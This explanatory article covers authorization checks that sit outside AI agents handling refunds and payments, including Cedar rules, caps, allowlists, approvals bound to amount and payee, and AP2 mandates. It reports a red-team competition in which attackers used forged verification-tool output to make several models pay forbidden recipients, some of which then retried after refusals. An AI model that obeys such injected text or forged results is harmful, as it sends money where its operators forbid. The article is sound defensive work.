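### What the check reads

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, offers such a check as part of its service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check sits outside the model because a company can't trust the model's plan, and so can't rely on the model to enforce limits on that plan.

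In a refund example from AWS, the check receives two sets of fields. The user's login supplies a username and a role, and the model's tool call supplies the function's name, an order number and an amount of $450. The check then applies rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, the check refuses everything by default, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it:

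allow = (at least one "permit" rule matches) and (no "forbid" rule matches)

Suppose one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A $450 refund on a 100-day-old order matches both rules, so the check blocks it.

The check does not use the conversation as input, because an attacker can add text to it and interpreting that text would require a model, which would bring back the original weakness. If 200 differently worded emails all lead the model to make the same request, and the records haven't changed, the check returns the same result 200 times. Honest explanations have no effect either, so a customer who has closed their old bank account and needs the refund sent elsewhere has to wait for an employee.

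The check is still only as reliable as the values it uses. AWS points out that the model supplies the values in the tool call but cannot alter those from the login. In AWS's 90-day rule, the order date comes from the tool call, so a wrong date from the model could let an old order through. The furniture shop can avoid this by using the order number to look up the date in its own orders table. Emails from customers also come without a login, so the shop's rules have to be safe whoever wrote the email.

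### Permissions, allowlists, caps and rate limits

A field-level write permission specifies which fields a program may change, and sometimes which values it may enter. The shop's email software could be allowed to set an order's status to "claimed" and add a note, but not to change the price. Tenable's booking agent was able to change the price.

A company also has to consider which permissions it gives to the same agent. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about an AI that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. Companies commonly divide these tasks among employees so that nobody can both invent a supplier and pay it. Giving one agent all three permissions removes that protection, even if each permission seems reasonable on its own.

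An allowlist of payees prevents payments to anyone else, provided the agent can't edit the list, as the coordinator in Alhindi's accounts team could.

A cap on each payment does not limit the total. If the furniture shop capped refunds only at €150 per order, refunds on 200 orders could cost it €30,000. The payment company Dakota lets customers give each payee a separate budget, so adding a payee would increase the total an agent can spend. Dakota therefore requires an overall cap on the amount or number of payments before anyone can add a payee.

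A rate limit restricts how many times an action can run in a given period. In Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, the software passes the number of calls so far and the hour of the day to the authorization check, along with the values the model supplies. The software has to keep the count itself because a hijacked model could supply any number.

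### A refund on order 4417

Suppose the customer for order 4417 has paid for a dining table, a payment event has settled the order, and the table has arrived. The customer emails to say that one leg is scratched and asks for €100 back. The shop lets its model request refunds with a function that accepts only an order number and an amount. Code always sends the refund to the account that paid, so the model cannot choose the recipient.

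The first rule compares the request with the shop's payment records:

refund ≤ money received − money already refunded

The shop also holds a refund request for an employee to review if it would bring total refunds on that order above €150, or if it would bring the day's automatic refunds above €500 or above ten refunds.

| Refund requested | What the shop's records contain | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
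| €100 | €1,240 received, nothing refunded | Allow |
| €1,240 | €1,240 received, nothing refunded | Hold for an employee |
| €2,480 | €1,240 received, nothing refunded | Refuse |
| €100 | Order "claimed", nothing received | Refuse |
| €100 | €1,240 received, but €450 in automatic refunds today | Hold for an employee |

If the leg isn't scratched, the customer still gets €100 they don't deserve. The check can't verify the damage, but it limits the loss on each order to €150. If a hijacked model requests a refund on another customer's order, the money goes to that customer, not the attacker.

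The daily cap also limits the shop's losses from automatic refunds to €500 a day, even if it receives 200 hostile emails. Losses could still reach €15,000 in 30 days if nobody notices, so the system should alert an employee when refunds reach the cap.

Two requests that arrive at the same moment could both pass the check if neither has updated the total yet. To prevent this, the code has to check the total and reserve the money in a single database operation. Dakota similarly counts scheduled payments against an agent's budget before they go out.

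Programmers can also get the rules wrong. AWS's documentation describes a rule for refunds of "$500 or less", but the code below it permits only refunds under $500. AWS provides software that uses mathematical logic to find rules that contradict each other, allow everything or can never allow anything. It can also compare an old set of rules with a new one. In one example, a programmer adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but permits more orders. The $500 mistake is harder to find this way because the rule is logically consistent, even though it isn't what the company wanted.

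### APort Vault

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), published in September, reports the largest test of such a check on payments. Between March and August 2026, members of the public competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to make an AI agent at a simulated bank pay recipients its rules did not permit. They made 4,371 usable attempts in 1,128 sessions. Uchibeke then replayed these attacks on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

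Each attack ran with and without an authorization check that followed the Open Agent Passport, a standard for recording what an agent may do. Without the check, the simulated bank made any transfer the model requested. In one version the model received only the attacker's last message, and in another it received all of the attacker's messages in order. Uchibeke counted the transfers that went through instead of relying on a model's judgement of the conversation. This was sensible because when two other models judged the same runs, one missed 36 percent of the confirmed cases.

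The bank had five levels with different rules, and each attack ran only at the level it was written for.

| Level | Payments the rules permit | Runs without the check in which the model requested a payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to anyone | 10.9% |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to three recipients | 3.0% |
| 3 | Up to $500 to one recipient, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one recipient, with caps and an audit code | 79.4% |
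| 5 | None | 25.3% |

The main results come from levels 2 to 4, where the rules permit some recipients and forbid others.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The number of runs differs because some models did not complete every version. Among the 68,970 cases that ran both ways with the same model and messages, forbidden recipients received money 105 times without the check and never with it. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the check did not work by making them more cautious.

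The check evaluated 25,640 transfer calls at these levels and refused 187, of which 148 named a forbidden recipient. The others had an invalid amount, exceeded a limit or lacked an audit code.

A zero in so many runs looks like overwhelming evidence, but many runs repeated attacks from the same session. The 69,297 runs with the check came from 790 sessions. If each session had an independent chance p of success, the largest p that would still produce no successes at least 5 percent of the time satisfies:

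(1 − p)⁷⁹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/790 ≈ 0.38%

Uchibeke gives this figure as the upper limit. However, the check refused any recipient who was not on a list, and the study used the same list to count forbidden recipients. Working code had to produce a zero, so the result mainly confirms that the software followed its rules. The 140 payments made without the check are more informative, because they show that current models sometimes send money to the wrong recipient under pressure. They came from only 24 sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them.

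The check allowed payments to complete in 25,370 runs, so it didn't block everything. Nearly all of these runs were at level 4, where the agent's instructions told it to process documented transfers to one approved address. It is unclear from these runs whether the check would suit a working business, because every request in the study came from an attack, not an ordinary customer.

Some of those permitted payments may still have been fraudulent, because the allowlist restricts where money can go but does not check whether the requester is entitled to have it sent there or has given a true reason. Uchibeke did not try to establish which requests were legitimate.

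At level 5, the instructions told the model to call the transfer function and said a guard would intercept the call. Payments went through in 5,362 of 22,320 runs without the check and in none of the 20,109 with it. After a refusal, the models often tried again, making 9,385 calls in 4,960 runs. A company that logs refusals would see these repeated calls, and a rate limit could stop them.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the standard, and designed, ran and analysed the test alone. Others can recalculate the main counts from the published data and scoring code, but cannot use them to tell how the check would perform on a real company's payments. The level 4 check was also stricter than the published version of the rules, because it required an audit code that this version does not enforce.

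### Forged verification results

The agent at level 2 could use a tool to verify recipients before paying them. Most of the 140 forbidden payments involved a fake result from that tool. In 103 attempts from eight sessions, the attacker's message included text imitating the tool's output and stating that the recipient had passed.

When the replay included all of the attacker's messages, this text led to 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 runs. Seven models made these payments: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, two DeepSeek models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max. The Claude and Gemini models, GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 made none.

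This resembles what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection. The attacker did not need to get the model to break a rule, because the model treated the bank's required check as already done. With the authorization check in place, the same attempts produced no forbidden payments in 1,234 full replays. That check compared the recipient with the list again and did not rely on the conversation as evidence of earlier verification.

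Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient at levels 2 to 4, even without the check, but they were tested only against attacks written for this competition. No attack at these levels worked on more than five models, so switching models instead of using the check would probably stop a known attack without giving much protection against the next one.

### Linking an approval to an amount and a payee

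The shop's rules hold a €1,240 refund until an employee approves it. An approval is useful only if it applies to exactly the action that follows. European banks already face the problem of ensuring this when customers approve online payments.

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment providers to show customers the amount and the payee when they have to authenticate an online payment. The provider must then generate a code that is valid only for that amount and payee, and any change to either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees.

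The regulation applies to banks and other payment providers, not to a shop's internal approvals, but the shop can use the same method. If an employee approves a €1,240 refund to the account that paid for order 4417, the approval should cover only that order, amount and account. The software should save these details and use them to issue the refund. If someone changes the amount to €1,420, the employee has to approve the refund again.

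Ordinary code should also write what the employee reads, using the values in the request:

*Refund €1,240 to the account that paid for order 4417. Money received: €1,240. Earlier refunds: none. Return of the table: not recorded.*

If a model summarised the request instead, a hostile email could affect the summary as well as the refund. The employee may still need to read the email, but the screen should present it as the customer's account of events, separate from the shop's own records. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that language models acting as automated reviewers caught 98 percent of attacks when software produced the approval text from the actual action, up from 30 percent. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

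### Checking the payee's name

Most people can't tell from an account number who owns the account, so an employee could approve a payment to the wrong payee without noticing. A European Union regulation has required banks in the eurozone to check the payee's name against the account number since 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries outside the eurozone have until 9 July 2027. In the United States, the Federal Reserve introduced a similar tool for financial institutions in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026).

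Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results: a match, a close match, no match, and no verification possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name associated with the account. The payer can proceed whatever the result, and the money still goes to the account number they entered. If they ignore a warning and the money reaches the wrong person, their bank is generally not responsible.

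The regulation relies on someone reading the warning. If the shop's software sends payments automatically, it needs a rule that holds any payment without a full match. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit many payments together, so a shop that pays all its suppliers in a weekly batch might receive no warnings.

The shop should take the payee's name from its own supplier records. If it copied both the name and the account number from an invoice, the bank could confirm only that the two match, not that the shop owes anyone money.

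False warnings are common enough to be a problem. In *Verification of Payee*, written for the Euro Banking Association, Kirchmann explains that banks have no common method for matching names. A typing error, a trading name or a character limit can produce a mismatch for a genuine supplier. Kirchmann warns that frequent mismatches can lead people to ignore later warnings.

The EU is also revising its wider payment rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026. According to Mondaq, the new articles on payee verification will apply 27 months after the regulation enters into force, so the current rules will remain relevant for some time.

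### The Agent Payments Protocol

Approval is harder to arrange when an agent buys something without its owner present. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by AI agents, whether or not a person is present. In April 2026 (28 April, according to PPC Land), Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its login standards, and released version 0.2, which added payments with no person present.

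AP2 records a person's approval in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. The payment mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout's contents. If someone changes the items or the price, the hash no longer matches.

When the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign both mandates. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance, which Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes as an open mandate. Once the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase. The merchant and the payment provider then check that the closed mandate falls within the user's limits.

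AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, which include permitted payees, a range of amounts, a total budget and conditions for using the mandate again. Suppose the furniture shop's owner signs an open mandate to restock dining tables, with these limits:

| Limit | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Payee | The shop's usual manufacturer |
| Price of each purchase | €600 to €800 |
| Total budget | €2,400 |
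| Expiry | End of the month |

The agent could then buy a table for €780 during the night. The payment provider would refuse a purchase for €7,800 or from a different manufacturer, no matter what the agent had read. It would also refuse a fourth table at €780, because that would bring the total to €3,120.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the user's approval screen to run without a language model. Mandate checks must also run in ordinary, predictable code, even if the merchant uses a model for other work. Each purchase produces signed receipts, so the parties to a dispute can compare what the user approved with what the agent bought.

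An open mandate gives weaker control than the approval described in Article 5 of the EU regulation, because it covers any purchase within a range rather than one exact payment. If the shop already had plenty of dining tables, the agent could still buy three more without exceeding its limits. Narrow limits and an early expiry reduce this problem, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time to finish its task.

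AP2 is a specification, so it doesn't show how much fraud these mandates prevent. Competing standards may also emerge. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip standards for payment cards, has asked for feedback on its own draft framework for agents that pay by card.

### Which actions merit a person's time

Sending every action to an employee for approval could avoid most of these design questions, but AWS warns that relying mainly on human review sacrifices automation and can lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them properly. If 99 of every 100 refund requests are genuine, an employee who approves all of them will be right 99 times but will also approve the one that isn't genuine.

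The furniture shop can estimate when a review is worthwhile. It should have an employee review a request if:

chance of fraud × chance the employee notices × loss > cost of the review

Suppose 1 percent of refund requests are fraudulent, an employee notices 80 percent of those, and an unjustified refund is lost for good. A three-minute review costs €1.20 if the employee's time costs €24 an hour. The break-even refund is then:

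€1.20 / (0.01 × 0.8) = €150

Reviewing a €40 refund saves €0.32 on average, while reviewing a €1,240 refund saves €9.92. If the shop receives 600 refund requests a month and 60 are above €150, reviewing only those 60 takes three hours a month instead of 30.

The calculation leaves out how reviewing many small refunds can reduce an employee's attention. An employee who has just approved 50 refunds of €20 may check the next one less carefully, even if it is for €1,240. The 80 percent figure would then drop for every request, including the large ones. The chance of fraud can also change, since attackers who learn of a €150 threshold may keep their requests below it. The daily cap is meant to limit the loss from such requests.

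The EU regulation's exemptions offer some guidance on which payments can go ahead without a new approval. A bank may skip authentication when a customer pays someone on their list of trusted payees. Adding a payee to the list always requires authentication, so approving a payee once can replace approving each later payment to them. Banks may also skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only until those payments exceed €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which limit the bank uses. For larger payments, a bank can skip authentication only if its fraud rate is low enough, the amount is below a set threshold and the payment shows no signs of risk, such as unusual spending.

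The shop could divide its own actions in a similar way.

| Action | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Record that a customer claims to have paid | Code |
| Refund €40 on a settled order | Code, within the daily cap |
| Pay a known supplier the amount on a purchase order | Code |
| Refund €1,240 | An employee |
| Pay a supplier more than the purchase order | An employee |
| Change a supplier's bank account | An employee, who calls the number already on file |
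| Send customers' details to someone outside the shop | An employee |

The last two actions may involve no immediate payment, so a rule based only on the amount would miss them. A changed bank account affects every later payment to that supplier, and the shop cannot recall customer details after sending them.

An employee also needs information that could lead them to refuse. For the €1,240 refund, they could check whether the warehouse has received the returned table. If the only evidence is the customer's email, the employee can judge the request little better than the model can, and the shop should wait for the table.

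When the employee approves the refund, the code should run the authorization check again before sending the money, in case another refund on the same order has gone out since the request. If nobody responds, the request should expire without a payment.
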